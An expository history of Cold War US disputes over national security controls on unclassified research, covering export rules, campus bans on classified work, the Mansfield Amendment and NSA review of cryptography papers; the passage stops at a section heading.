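# Cold War settlements between scientific openness and national security controls in the United States

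## How the US government can restrict science, and why a dispute began in the 1970s

From the late 1970s into the 1990s, the US government and American scientists argued over how far national security could justify limits on unclassified research. Defense officials worried that the Soviet Union was building weapons with American know-how. Many scientists replied that open publication kept American research ahead. The resulting settlement was an understanding about which legal instruments the government may use on which kinds of research. Most of it is not written into statute, so it can change without a vote in Congress. Under the settlement, research whose results scientists ordinarily publish stays open unless the government classifies it. The Scientist's *Understanding Export Controls*, written while the Soviet Union still existed, called the exemption of academic research "a balance among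 the conflicting purposes of government" and said it rested on a shared understanding.

### The five levers

The usual list of ways the US government can restrict science has five items: classification, export controls, conditions in research contracts, voluntary agreements with researchers, and limits on foreign visitors. The list comes from the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the report of a group known as the Corson panel after its chairman.

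Classification is the formal marking of information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. It is the strictest control because it shuts out everyone without both a security clearance and a need to know, including Americans. Its legal basis is an executive order, which each president can rewrite, and President Reagan issued his own version in April 1982. About 7,000 officials worldwide could make the initial decision to classify. They could classify only information that the government owned or controlled, or that was produced by or for it, and the order exempted basic research with no clear relation to national security. Government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees had to protect classified material, and various statutes set stringent penalties for mishandling it.

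Reagan's order dropped a Carter-era clause that had protected private research from classification if its authors had never had access to classified information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in the work. In *National Security Controls and Scientific Information*, a brief for Congress, Relyea (1982) noted that without this clause, officials might classify private data that need an export license, because such data are arguably "under the control" of the government. He thought they had little prospect of doing so without violating the Constitution.

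The US government has two sets of export controls. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department, cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), run by the State Department, cover military items and related technical data. Both apply to unclassified information, and both define "export" so broadly that a conversation can count as one. They bind anyone who shares controlled data with foreign nationals, whom later export law calls "foreign persons" (roughly anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee). In some circumstances this applies even to sharing within the United States, an idea that grew into the rules on deemed exports.

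The exemptions mattered more to most academics than the prohibitions. In 1982 the EAR gave automatic permission, under what it called a general license, for data available to the public through publications or open conferences, for scientific information not "directly and significantly" related to industrial processes, and for most university teaching. The ITAR covered a narrower range of subjects, but its only exemption of much use to scientists was for data already published. Still, few campuses noticed either set of rules. The Commerce Department processed more than 71,000 license applications in fiscal 1981, most of them for exports of goods or data by industrial firms. The State Department processed 35,800, mostly for defense hardware, and its officials guessed that universities accounted for five to ten a year at most.

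Under the Export Administration Act as it stood in 1982, a company that willfully violated the law could be fined $1 million or five times the value of the export, whichever was greater. An individual could be fined $250,000, imprisoned for ten years, or both. In practice, officials relied much more on administrative penalties, such as civil fines and the loss of export privileges. The 1982 figures are no longer current law. The act later expired, and *Presentation on Deemed Export Controls*, from COGR, an association of research universities, describes how an emergency order of 2001, renewed yearly, kept the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in force.

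The government pays for much university research and can write limits on publication into the contracts. These limits bind only those who sign, and a university can refuse them by turning down the money. A university that breaks the terms faces the usual consequences of breaching a contract, including the risk to future funding. In January 1982, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, proposed a general scheme of this kind. Researchers on designated projects would submit manuscripts for review before publication, and the Defense Department would have 30 to 60 days to object. If it objected, the author would have to change the paper or apply for an export license. The National Academy of Sciences pointed out that this went well beyond existing export law because it would restrict publication inside the United States.

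Voluntary agreements carry no legal penalty, but the prospect of legal restrictions puts pressure on scientists to accept them. The one working example in 1982 was in cryptography, the study of codes, where researchers sent papers to the National Security Agency (NSA) when they submitted them to a journal. In January 1982, Admiral Bobby Inman, a former NSA director who was then deputy director of the CIA, told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that if scientists would not cooperate, public outrage would lead to a law. According to Relyea, Inman suggested extending review to other fields, including lasers, computer software and crop projections, and to the start of research as well as its publication.

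Finally, the government can restrict foreign scientists' visits. It can refuse a visa, attach conditions to a visit, or deport a visitor who breaks the terms of admission. Applicants must prove they are eligible, and courts almost never second-guess a refusal. These controls don't bind American scientists directly, but they can draw universities into enforcement. When N. V. Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert, planned to visit four universities, the State Department asked in December 1981 that he see only theoretical work and stay away from anything the Defense Department funded, classified or not. Stanford answered that it could not receive him on those terms.

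### What the Constitution leaves out of reach

Because of the First Amendment, the US government has no easy way to stop scientists from publishing work that uses neither government money nor classified information. American courts treat a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs, as the least tolerable form of censorship, and a requirement to get a license before publishing is a prior restraint. The Supreme Court has accepted in principle that national security could justify one, for example to hide troop movements in wartime. But as of 1982 it had never approved one on that ground, and in 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

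Export rules pass this constitutional test mainly when the speech is part of a deal. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a federal appeals court upheld the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) by interpreting them to cover only technical data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the government's munitions list. If the information also had peaceful uses, the court required that the speaker know, or have reason to know, that the recipient wanted it for a prohibited use. Commercial speech also gets weaker protection. Outside those two areas, Justice Department lawyers advised that applying export rules to speech might well be unconstitutional in many circumstances. Contract terms are easier to defend because the researcher has agreed to them beforehand.

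Nuclear weapons information has a statute of its own. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on the design of atomic weapons and on the production of nuclear material are "born classified": they are secret from the moment someone writes them down, with no decision by any official. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* notes that this holds even for work done privately without federal aid. Whether the Constitution permits so much is less clear. In 1979 the government won an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A Wisconsin newspaper then printed similar information and the case collapsed before an appeals court could rule on the principle. (A separate statute lets the patent office keep inventions secret.)

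### From products to know-how

Most of these powers were decades old by the 1970s, and one earlier attempt to extend them to unclassified information had failed. In the early 1950s the Commerce Department required scientists to write "Export license not required" on the envelope when they mailed unclassified findings abroad. In 1954 it opened an Office of Strategic Information to discourage the release of unclassified data that might help hostile states. Nobody defined "strategic information" clearly, the press and scientists complained to Congress, and the office closed in 1957.

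Détente, the easing of relations with Moscow, then loosened export controls. Wallerstein (1982), in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, describes a 1969 export law that openly encouraged trade with communist countries, followed by eleven US-Soviet agreements on science and technology between 1972 and 1974. Trade grew, much of it in products with both military and civil uses, such as computer hardware and machines for grinding ball bearings.

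The intellectual basis for tighter control came from the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. The task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics, and concluded that the government should focus on controlling design and manufacturing know-how rather than products. A country that buys an American machine can use it, but can rarely learn how to make the current model by taking it apart. If it learns how to design and manufacture such machines, it can go on to make its own improvements, and the United States can't take that knowledge back.

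The report ranked 17 ways of transferring technology according to how actively the giver teaches the receiver. Turnkey factories and licenses with extensive teaching ranked highest, and commercial literature and trade exhibits ranked lowest. It recommended that the government drop controls on most products and focus on the more active channels. It held that if both countries were advancing by small steps along the same track, export controls could preserve an American lead only for a time, but that a "revolutionary" American advance was worth protecting in full, partly because few people understood it at first.

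Read literally, the Bucy report gave little support for controlling science. It held that applied research and development affected a nation's strategic capability much less than manufacturing detail did, and it noted that the fundamental science behind jet engines was already largely public. It covered only the channels that industrial firms encounter, so it offered little evidence either way about universities. But universities train people, who carry know-how with them. The report rated training in high-technology areas as highly effective at transferring technology in three of the four industries it studied. It recommended better control over the training of communist countries' citizens at advanced American institutes, and close monitoring of scientific exchanges between governments.

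The Defense Department adopted the approach in 1977, and Congress wrote it into the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required the department to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies. By 1982 the list was about 700 pages long. Parts of it were classified, so scientists trying to comply could not read the whole list.

### The official alarm

Relations with Moscow worsened sharply soon afterwards. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and sent the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile, and the Carter administration responded to the invasion by embargoing grain and technology. After Poland's government imposed martial law, Reagan cancelled some scientific exchanges and let others lapse.

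Soviet acquisition of Western technology became the official reason for new controls. The main public document was a CIA report, *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology*, which the Congressional Research Service (1982) reprinted for Congress. It said the Soviets ran a national program to acquire American and Western technology, and called stopping it "one of the most complex and urgent issues facing the Free World today". Inman had sent the Senate a copy on April 3, ahead of hearings (*Letter to Sam Nunn from B. R. Inman*, 1982). William Casey, the CIA's director, told a magazine that the Soviets had enjoyed "pretty much of a free ride on our R&D". Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's network to a gigantic vacuum cleaner and said the weaknesses it exploited included the universities' wish to run their own affairs.

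These statements lumped together purchase, theft, bribery, front companies and scientific exchange. The Corson panel agreed that the Soviet effort was large but disputed how much came through open science, judging that share to be very small.

Officials also turned to new tools because, according to the National Academy of Sciences, companies were now paying for much of the research in fields such as microelectronics, robotics and cryptography, for purely civilian purposes. The government had lost its monopoly on new knowledge in parts of those fields. Classification and contract terms might no longer be enough to prevent leaks, whereas export rules appeared to apply to everyone.

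### Export rules at the conference door

In 1977 an NSA employee wrote privately to an engineering society, warning that papers on cryptography at its coming symposium might break arms export law. The symposium went ahead and the government took no action. In February 1980, a few days before a small international meeting on magnetic bubble memory, a way of storing computer data, the Commerce Department officially told the organizers, the American Vacuum Society, that speaking to foreigners at the meeting was an export of technical data. Violators could face large fines and up to ten years in prison. The society withdrew its invitations to scientists from Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union. Chinese scientists could attend after signing a promise not to pass on what they learned to nationals of 18 countries, including China.

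That same month the State Department kept eight Soviet scientists (nine by Relyea's count) away from a meeting on lasers and fusion. In December the director of a Pentagon program on very fast integrated circuits said export rules might be applied to unclassified results, and suggested admitting only citizens and immigrants to Defense-funded projects. The presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California protested. They wrote that the only realistic way to contain such research was to classify the whole program, which they thought would defeat its own purpose.

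The Pentagon assigned the dispute to a task force under William Perry, a former under secretary of defense, which produced one of the first proposals for matching types of research to types of control. It recommended no controls on basic research, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for research with commercial proprietary value, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for dual-use work of distinct military sensitivity, and classification for technology with only a defense use. The incidents continued. In August 1982, with less than ten days' notice, the Defense Department blocked papers at an optical engineering symposium in San Diego, and authors withdrew more than 150 of the 626 on the program.

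The White House responded by ordering two studies. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a directive of December 23, followed up on the Corson panel's report. It assigned a group under the president's science office to study which unclassified research, if any, needed control, and whether contract terms could replace other means of control for federally funded work. *National Security Study Directive on US Technology Transfer Policy* (1983), issued on February 25, was much broader. It noted that the last comparable effort dated from 1978 and called for a comprehensive policy to stop the flow of strategic technology to communist countries, covering critical technologies, the role of the intelligence agencies, and the effects on trade and foreign policy. Academia appeared only in the last of its six items, alongside industry, under public awareness of the problem.

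## Universities that refused classified research after the Vietnam protests

Several leading universities had stopped doing classified work on campus well before the Reagan White House began studying controls on campus research. Stanford, Pennsylvania and MIT all tightened their rules between 1966 and 1975, under pressure from faculty and from students protesting against the Vietnam War. These bans are university rules, not laws, and universities enforce them by turning down contracts.

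The idea of refusing classified research predated the Vietnam War. In 1955, Dean McGeorge Bundy told a Senate subcommittee that classified contracts could easily contaminate a university's essential freedom, according to The Harvard Crimson's *University Refuses Sanction for Secret Research*.

### What a campus ban forbids and what it allows

Stanford's rule is unusually exact. The faculty senate adopted it on April 24, 1969, and last amended it in 2016. Under the current text of Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), a research program requires secrecy if any one of these is true:

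- Some part of the documents that set up the project can't be freely published.
- The sponsor will probably restrict publication for more than 90 days, the time allowed for checking that a paper doesn't give away the sponsor's own confidential information.
- The work depends so heavily on confidential data that a team member without access to them couldn't take a full part in it.

Stanford won't run a secret research program, whether the sponsor is the Pentagon or a company. It won't award a degree for a secret thesis or count work toward promotion if some members of the board that reviews appointments can't read it. It also won't sign a contract that stops it from disclosing the contract's existence, general subject, sponsor or results. Other universities' policies also mention security clearances. According to the opinion piece *A controversial new policy* (Duarte and Rose, 2003), the University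 of Pennsylvania pledged in 1970 never to accept agreements that required its people to obtain them.

Bans on classified research still allow much military work. Professors can take Pentagon money for research that anyone may read. At Stanford, researchers may use export-controlled or other restricted information if it is peripheral to the project. The rules usually don't cover private consulting either. David Goddard, the University of Pennsylvania's provost, said the university's limits on secrecy didn't apply to professors' private projects or their work on government panels (Schumach, 1966, *Pennsylvania University Clarifies Its Policy on Secret Research Contracts*). Off-campus laboratories are the largest exception, and MIT's written policy exempts one by name.

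### Pennsylvania: Spice Rack and Summit

The University of Pennsylvania held two contracts for secret weapons research, Spice Rack from the Air Force and Summit from the Army. Its Institute for Cooperative Research was studying crop-killing agents and chemicals that disable people. Time magazine described the work as not much of a secret on campus. Students picketed the institute in October 1965. According to the university archivists' summary in the *Donald Shipley Murray Papers*, the faculty objected that secret and unpublished research violated the university's mission of sharing information.

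In September 1966 the administration made a concession by backing a committee of eight faculty members to review any future contract that limited publication. University officials told Schumach that President Gaylord Harnwell would heed strong opposition from the committee. Existing contracts would continue because the university had no right to break them on its own, but it would ask sponsors to relax their terms. Goddard also reserved the right to keep research secret in a declared national emergency. He estimated that fewer than 20 of the university's roughly 800 contracts were in dispute.

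Harnwell then tried to transfer Spice Rack and Summit to the University City Science Center, a separate research organization near campus. Opponents saw this as a way to keep the projects under unofficial university control. The dispute led to a three-day sit-in in 1967, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Changing Times*. Another sit-in began in February 1969, and The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Classified Information* (1992) reports that about 400 students were there on its second morning. They said they would stay until the trustees acted, and the 1970 pledge followed.

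### Stanford: the electronics laboratories and SRI

Stanford admitted in May 1966 that its electronics laboratories had been running a CIA-sponsored study of communications and surveillance for eight years, alongside classified contracts for the armed services. According to Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), Frederick Terman, who had built up Stanford's engineering school, and William Rambo of the electronics laboratories defended the work by arguing that academic freedom included the freedom to do classified research. Rambo added that nearly all the faculty involved and a third of the students held clearances. After a year's study, a faculty subcommittee largely agreed with them. It found little evidence that secrecy had eroded academic values and thought keeping students out of classified projects would be paternalistic.

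Opposition to classified research at Stanford grew as the war escalated. On April 9, 1969, protesters seized the Applied Electronics Laboratory, which did most of the university's classified work, and held it for nine days. They used its print shop to publish exposés of the laboratory's research. The dean of engineering, Joseph Pettit, hoping to head off harsher rules, announced that his school would take no more classified contracts. On April 24, the academic senate passed a ban on classified research.

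About $2 million of the electronics laboratories' classified contracts no longer qualified. Stanford held $16.4 million in military contracts that year, so most of its Pentagon funding was probably unaffected. By the fall, one of the laboratories had closed. Twenty-five of its staff left for the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), taking $800,000 in contracts and $300,000 in overhead payments with them. Six others went into business for themselves.

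SRI was a contract research company that Stanford had founded in 1946 and still owned. Its work was much more military than the university's, with $28.7 million in military contracts in 1969 and projects that included counterinsurgency and chemical weapons. The protesters wanted Stanford to take control of SRI and change what it did. Most of a faculty-student committee preferred to sell it on terms that would bar "morally offensive" research. On May 13, the trustees chose to give up ownership without restrictions. SRI would buy its independence by paying Stanford 1 percent of its gross operating revenues, up to a total of $25 million. At the 1969 revenue level of $58 million, a year's payment would be about $580,000.

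### MIT: one laboratory let go, one kept

MIT had been moving secret work off its main campus since the early 1950s. It put Lincoln Laboratory, set up to work on air defense, outside the city, partly for lack of space and partly because President James Killian thought classified research didn't belong on the Cambridge campus. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), a faculty committee's report on MIT's research rules, traces the later policy. By 1966 MIT accepted contracts with security provisions only "in the most exceptional circumstances", except at Lincoln and at the Instrumentation Laboratory, where Charles Stark Draper's staff designed guidance systems for Polaris missiles and the Apollo moon missions.

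On March 4, 1969, faculty and students at MIT stopped research to protest the military uses of science. President Howard Johnson appointed a panel under William Pounds, dean of the management school, to review the two laboratories. In reports issued in May and October, the panel recommended more civilian projects, closer educational ties with the campus, intensive efforts to reduce classification, and a standing committee to oversee the laboratories. Activists doubted that MIT was sincere. Sternhell (1969), in *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC*, reported a protest coalition's claim that a leaked memorandum proved the plans for conversion to civilian work were a fraud.

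The executive committee of MIT's governing board barred new work on systems intended for deployment as weapons. Draper challenged the new policy and retired, as The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* reported in October 1969. On May 20, 1970, Johnson announced that MIT could keep running Lincoln under the directive but could not keep the Instrumentation Laboratory, despite financial consequences that Chan and colleagues call severe. MIT renamed the laboratory after Draper, and it became an independent nonprofit corporation on July 1, 1973. Draper Laboratory (1998) marked that date with a souvenir history.

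MIT divided its laboratories by whether they built weapons for use rather than by secrecy, and Lincoln Laboratory remained a classified facility. In 1975, MIT began to require the provost's approval for any classified project outside Lincoln. No provost approved one from then until 2002.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress was also trying to loosen the tie between universities and the military, for its own reasons. The Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, became law on November 19, 1969, as Section 203 of the military authorization act for fiscal 1970 (*Public Law 91-121*). It barred the Defense Department from funding any research project that lacked "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

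Senator Mike Mansfield said that scientists should not have to rely on the military for so much of their money (Physics Today, 1970). He calculated that the Defense Department's request would put $311 million into the sort of basic research universities do, compared with $277 million from the National Science Foundation, the civilian agency that exists to fund it.

The department applied the test more widely than the law required. It stopped some projects funded with money left over from earlier years, according to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970). The House Armed Services Committee warned in April 1970 that the clause was "fraught with danger" for research, and in May the House voted to drop it for the following year. Congress settled on a weaker version, which required only that research have, in the opinion of the secretary of defense, a potential relationship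 to a military function.

The amendment dealt with the military relevance of research, not whether researchers could publish it. A campus ban removed secret projects, while the amendment threatened research with the least obvious military use, which was also the least likely to be secret. Unclassified work with a stated military purpose, including much defense-funded computer science, could survive both.

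The test also depended on who was describing the project. After the Stanford ban, graduate students there compiled a file on about 100 of the university's Defense Department contracts. The Army's chief scientist told them, according to Leslie, that "Basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder." Professors tended to describe their contract work as fundamental science, while the Defense Department's contract monitors described the same work by its military applications.

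### Did the bans reduce secrecy or move it?

Much of the secret work moved elsewhere. Stanford staff took contracts to SRI worth about 40 percent of the $2 million that the ban had disqualified, and SRI continued as before under new ownership. Columbia handed its classified work to a new corporation, the Riverside Research Institute. Officials quoted in *Scholars and Secrecy* said the institute would have no corporate or financial connection with the university. In Philadelphia, The Daily Pennsylvanian found in 1992 that classified military research was continuing at the Science Center, a few blocks from campus.

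Even the formal separations were partial. Citing Draper Laboratory's 1979 annual report, Wiltshire wrote in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* that a third of the laboratory's directors had ties to MIT, and that more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there the previous year. MIT News reported that a later MIT committee found that the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defense program, paid for a minor part of campus research but a major part of Lincoln Laboratory's. Terman had already pointed out in 1966 that Harvard, despite its public ban, let professors do classified work as consultants or through joint programs with MIT, which he said some would call hypocrisy and others expediency.

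None of these accounts measures the total volume of secret research before and after the bans, but they give little reason to think it fell by much. The bans did change whom secrecy affected. Until the late 1960s MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory employed a "thesis declassification officer", a sign of how far military secrecy had reached into graduate education. Under the new rules a student could expect to finish a degree without a clearance, and a foreign student could join any project on campus. This was most of what the universities wanted. The bans achieved very little for protesters who wanted the weapons work itself to stop, and at SRI and Draper they ended what influence the university had.

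### How the bans made classification expensive

When a campus allowed secret work, an agency could classify a project and leave the research team where it was. At Stanford, an unarmed man in his seventies had guarded the building used for this work. Once a university banned secret work, it would have to drop or move any project that an agency classified. The agency would then need a cleared laboratory and cleared staff, and would probably lose the students, the foreign researchers and any professor who preferred to stay.

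Chan and colleagues found that bringing classified research back to MIT's campus would require closed laboratories, separate computer systems, a second management structure, and department heads with security clearances. Officials might classify a student's thesis halfway through, and unclassified papers could face prepublication review because one co-author also did classified work. The committee concluded that MIT would serve the country better by keeping its campus open and doing classified research in separate facilities.

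Universities were also willing to refuse research that carried restrictions short of classification. In 1984 the Defense Department proposed contract terms that would let its reviewers restrict some unclassified findings. The presidents of MIT, Caltech and Stanford told the White House that their universities would refuse research under those terms. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief, agreed with them, and the following year the administration made classification the only control on federally funded fundamental research, except where a statute provided otherwise. An agency that wanted to keep such research secret now generally had to classify it, and many of the best universities did not allow classified work on campus.

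It is hard to say how much the refusals contributed to that outcome, since the National Academy of Sciences and others were pressing for openness at the same time. Some universities also had less money to lose by refusing than others. The Harvard Crimson's *US Reverses Policy on Research Rules* (1985) put Harvard's government contracts at about $120 million, a fifth of its operating budget, but only a small share was for the Pentagon. Refusal also hinders the government less where a cleared laboratory is close by. An MIT professor can do the secret part of a project at Lincoln Laboratory and the rest in Cambridge. Classification is most disruptive when a project depends on students and foreign researchers throughout.

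The government also loses outside criticism when academics avoid secret work. Chan and colleagues warned that classified programs often get worse without rigorous review by qualified outsiders. They recommended that MIT hold clearances for faculty who advise on such programs, and that those faculty read the documents off campus.

### University policies today

Stanford's ban on classified research remains in force. Harvard University's *Openness in Research Policy* (2014) requires that investigators have the full right to publish, subject to safeguards for personal data, though the university has a process for exceptions. At MIT, the 2002 committee recommended ending classified research on campus entirely, whereas the existing rule allowed rare exceptions. Northeastern University's *Policy on Openness In Research* prohibits research on its campus whose results are classified or need outside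 approval. Under its *Classified Research Policy*, George Washington University generally refuses classified research.

Other universities allow more restricted research. Carnegie Mellon University confines it to semi-autonomous units. Syracuse University's *Classified or Proprietary Research* allows limits on publication of up to 36 months, and lets faculty attend closed meetings and view classified material if their own results stay open. The University System of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* lets researchers use classified information as long as they keep it off campus. Colorado State University is more open to classified work, and its *Classified Research* commits it to following the federal manual for contractors that handle classified information.

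Some universities have reopened the question of whether to refuse classified research. In 2003, Pennsylvania's president and provost asked whether the university should reconsider its 1970 pledge. Their question drew the protest from Duarte and Rose. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *University Committee Faculty Working Group on Classified Research Final Report* (2014) compares the campus's policy with those of nine other universities.

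## Voluntary review of cryptography papers by the National Security Agency

Campus bans kept secret projects out of universities but did not cover open research that an intelligence agency wanted kept quiet. Conflict over such research became acute in cryptography. In 1981 a committee of academics and one official of the National Security Agency (NSA) proposed a compromise in which authors would send the agency their papers before publication, and the agency could request changes but not order them. The arrangement lasted about ten years.

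### Why public-key cryptography alarmed the agency

The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Until 1976, it had little competition from published research. That year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published "New Directions in Cryptography" in an engineering journal. In older systems, sender and receiver had to share a secret key, and someone had to deliver it safely. Diffie and Hellman proposed that people could publish the key for encrypting messages and keep only the decrypting key secret. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical way to do this, now called RSA.

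RSA works because computers can multiply two large prime numbers quickly but can't easily recover them from the product. The receiver picks primes p and q and publishes their product n, along with an exponent a. The sender turns the message into a number m, raises it to the power a, divides by n and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows p and q can calculate a second exponent, x, such that ax leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). The receiver raises the number they received to the power x and divides by n, which gives m as the remainder.

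For example, if p is 3 and q is 11, then n is 33, and a and x can be 3 and 7. To encrypt the message 4, the sender cubes it to get 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves 4. The number 33 is easy to factor, but Landau explained in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, an article for mathematicians, that factoring a random hundred-digit number was essentially infeasible with the methods of the time. She asked whether the agency now proposed to suppress research on factoring.

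*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes several worries the agency had. Foreign governments might adopt codes the agency couldn't break, or learn from published papers that their existing codes were weak. Published work might also expose American codes, which stay in service for decades. Some American equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing systems to last through 2030.

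None of this research was classified. According to an internal NSA history declassified in 2009, the agency regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified, even though it acknowledged that the two men had worked without access to classified material (quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). The agency did not control the funding either. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for some of the work, including the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. The NSA had reviewed and approved that grant application, and its historians complained that the wording was too general for anyone to spot the threat.

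Researchers thought the greater danger was that businesses and private citizens had no good encryption. Hellman told Stanford's lawyers that weak commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security. There was some evidence for this. Landau reported that eavesdropping on the Agriculture Department's telephone calls had helped the Soviet Union buy record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973.

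### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers. He claimed that the society and its authors might face prosecution under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and other laws. Meyer listed the journal issues that carried Hellman's articles but did not name Hellman, and he gave only his own home address. Reporters at Science magazine discovered where he worked. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed.

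Hellman took Meyer's letter, which had no legal force, to John Schwartz, Stanford's counsel, who concluded that publishing was legal but that a prosecution under arms export law was conceivable. Hellman recalled Schwartz saying that Stanford would defend him in court but "we can't go to jail for you." Schwartz also advised against letting graduate students speak, since the university would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. On October 10, 1977, two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, stood on the stage at Cornell while Hellman presented their work. At MIT, Rivest temporarily stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper on the advice of the university's lawyers.

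The government then turned to patent law, which allows it to keep an invention secret once the inventor applies for a patent. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and a foundation connected with the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later, at the NSA's request, the patent office ordered Davida not to disclose the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents. If he did, he would risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not explain the order, say how long it would last or mention any way to appeal.

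Carl Nicolai and his co-inventors in Seattle received an order the same spring. Reason's *Data Privacy* describes their Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio that could also work on telephones. It was based on a design in which the transmitter and receiver follow the same synchronized, random-looking code, so nobody without the code can listen in. The inventors planned to sell it, and several companies had shown interest.

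Both cases attracted protests and press coverage, and the patent office backed down. It lifted Davida's order in June 1978, after his chancellor appealed to the NSF, and lifted Nicolai's in October. The official explanation in Davida's case was a "bureaucratic snafu". No court ruled on either order.

The legal basis for using export rules was also weakening. In a May 1978 memorandum, Justice Department lawyers told the president's science adviser that the ITAR were unconstitutional insofar as they restrained private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) points out that the memorandum was internal and did not bind the government, so researchers still faced some risk.

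### Inman's call for dialogue

Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA in July 1977, just as Meyer sent his letter. The academics' interest in cryptography puzzled him, because the only early buyers of encryption he knew of, apart from governments, were drug dealers. He visited Stanford, Berkeley and several companies, where researchers told him that commercial computer systems would soon need protection and that the government wasn't going to provide it.

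An internal panel gave Inman three choices: do nothing, ask Congress for new controls, or seek voluntary cooperation. He apparently tried legislation first, with a bill similar to the Atomic Energy Act. The agency's historians called the bill "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that affected academic freedom.

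In 1979 Inman made his case in public, which directors of the agency did not usually do. He said open publication was harming the agency's ability to gather and protect intelligence, and he called for a dialogue with academics. Some people feared that the government had too much power over private cryptography, but he said, "my concern is that the government has too little", according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories.

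The two sides also argued over research money. In 1975 the NSA had claimed that it alone could fund cryptography, but the NSF's lawyers found no basis for the claim. From 1977 the NSF let the agency comment on grant proposals but refused to accept unexplained objections. In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not pay for the cryptographic part of his work, and Inman telephoned to offer NSA money instead. Adleman protested because he feared that the agency would classify his results. The NSF gave him the grant that December, on the condition that he submit any results that might need classification to the NSF for review and delay publishing them for up to 60 days.

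MIT objected when it appeared that the same condition might apply to Rivest. It said the condition was unnecessary because MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The NSF agreed to different wording and funded Rivest in September 1981. MIT's practice was close to the system that the study group had by then recommended for everyone.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

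The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at Inman's request, with money from the NSF. Most of its nine members were mathematicians and computer scientists, and the rest were university administrators and Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered compulsory review. The NSA suggested a law that would make it a crime to publish, without a license, anything "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security". The group rejected this, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt they couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

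On January 5, 1981, the group approved a two-year trial. The review was to work as follows:

1. After consulting the technical societies, the NSA announces which topics it wants to see.
2. An author working on one of those topics sends the agency a manuscript at the same time as submitting it to a journal. Authors can decline to take part.
3. The agency returns the manuscript promptly. The group set no number of days.
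4. The agency may propose changes, deletions or a delay, or ask the author not to publish at all. It explains its reasons as far as it can.
5. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The committee's members would hold high-level clearances, but the agency would not have to follow their advice.
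6. If the author still refuses, the journal can print the paper unchanged. Neither author nor publisher faces a penalty under the agreement.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He wrote that the NSA should "perform its mission in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge that applied to working code systems. He thought a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one, because the agency could cite the group's report as proof that controls were needed. He also argued that withholding results would damage research, and that businesses' exposure to electronic spying was a greater risk than anything in the papers.

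In July 1981 an advisory panel to the NSF agreed with much of this. It called prepublication review unnecessary and likely to hurt American scientists' ability to stay at the forefront of the field. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* added that any competent mathematician in the relevant specialties could do such work. That included mathematicians abroad, whose papers the NSA had no way to review. The American Mathematical Society publicized the agency's requests without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computer science, encouraged authors to submit their papers but did not check whether they had.

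### What the agency changed

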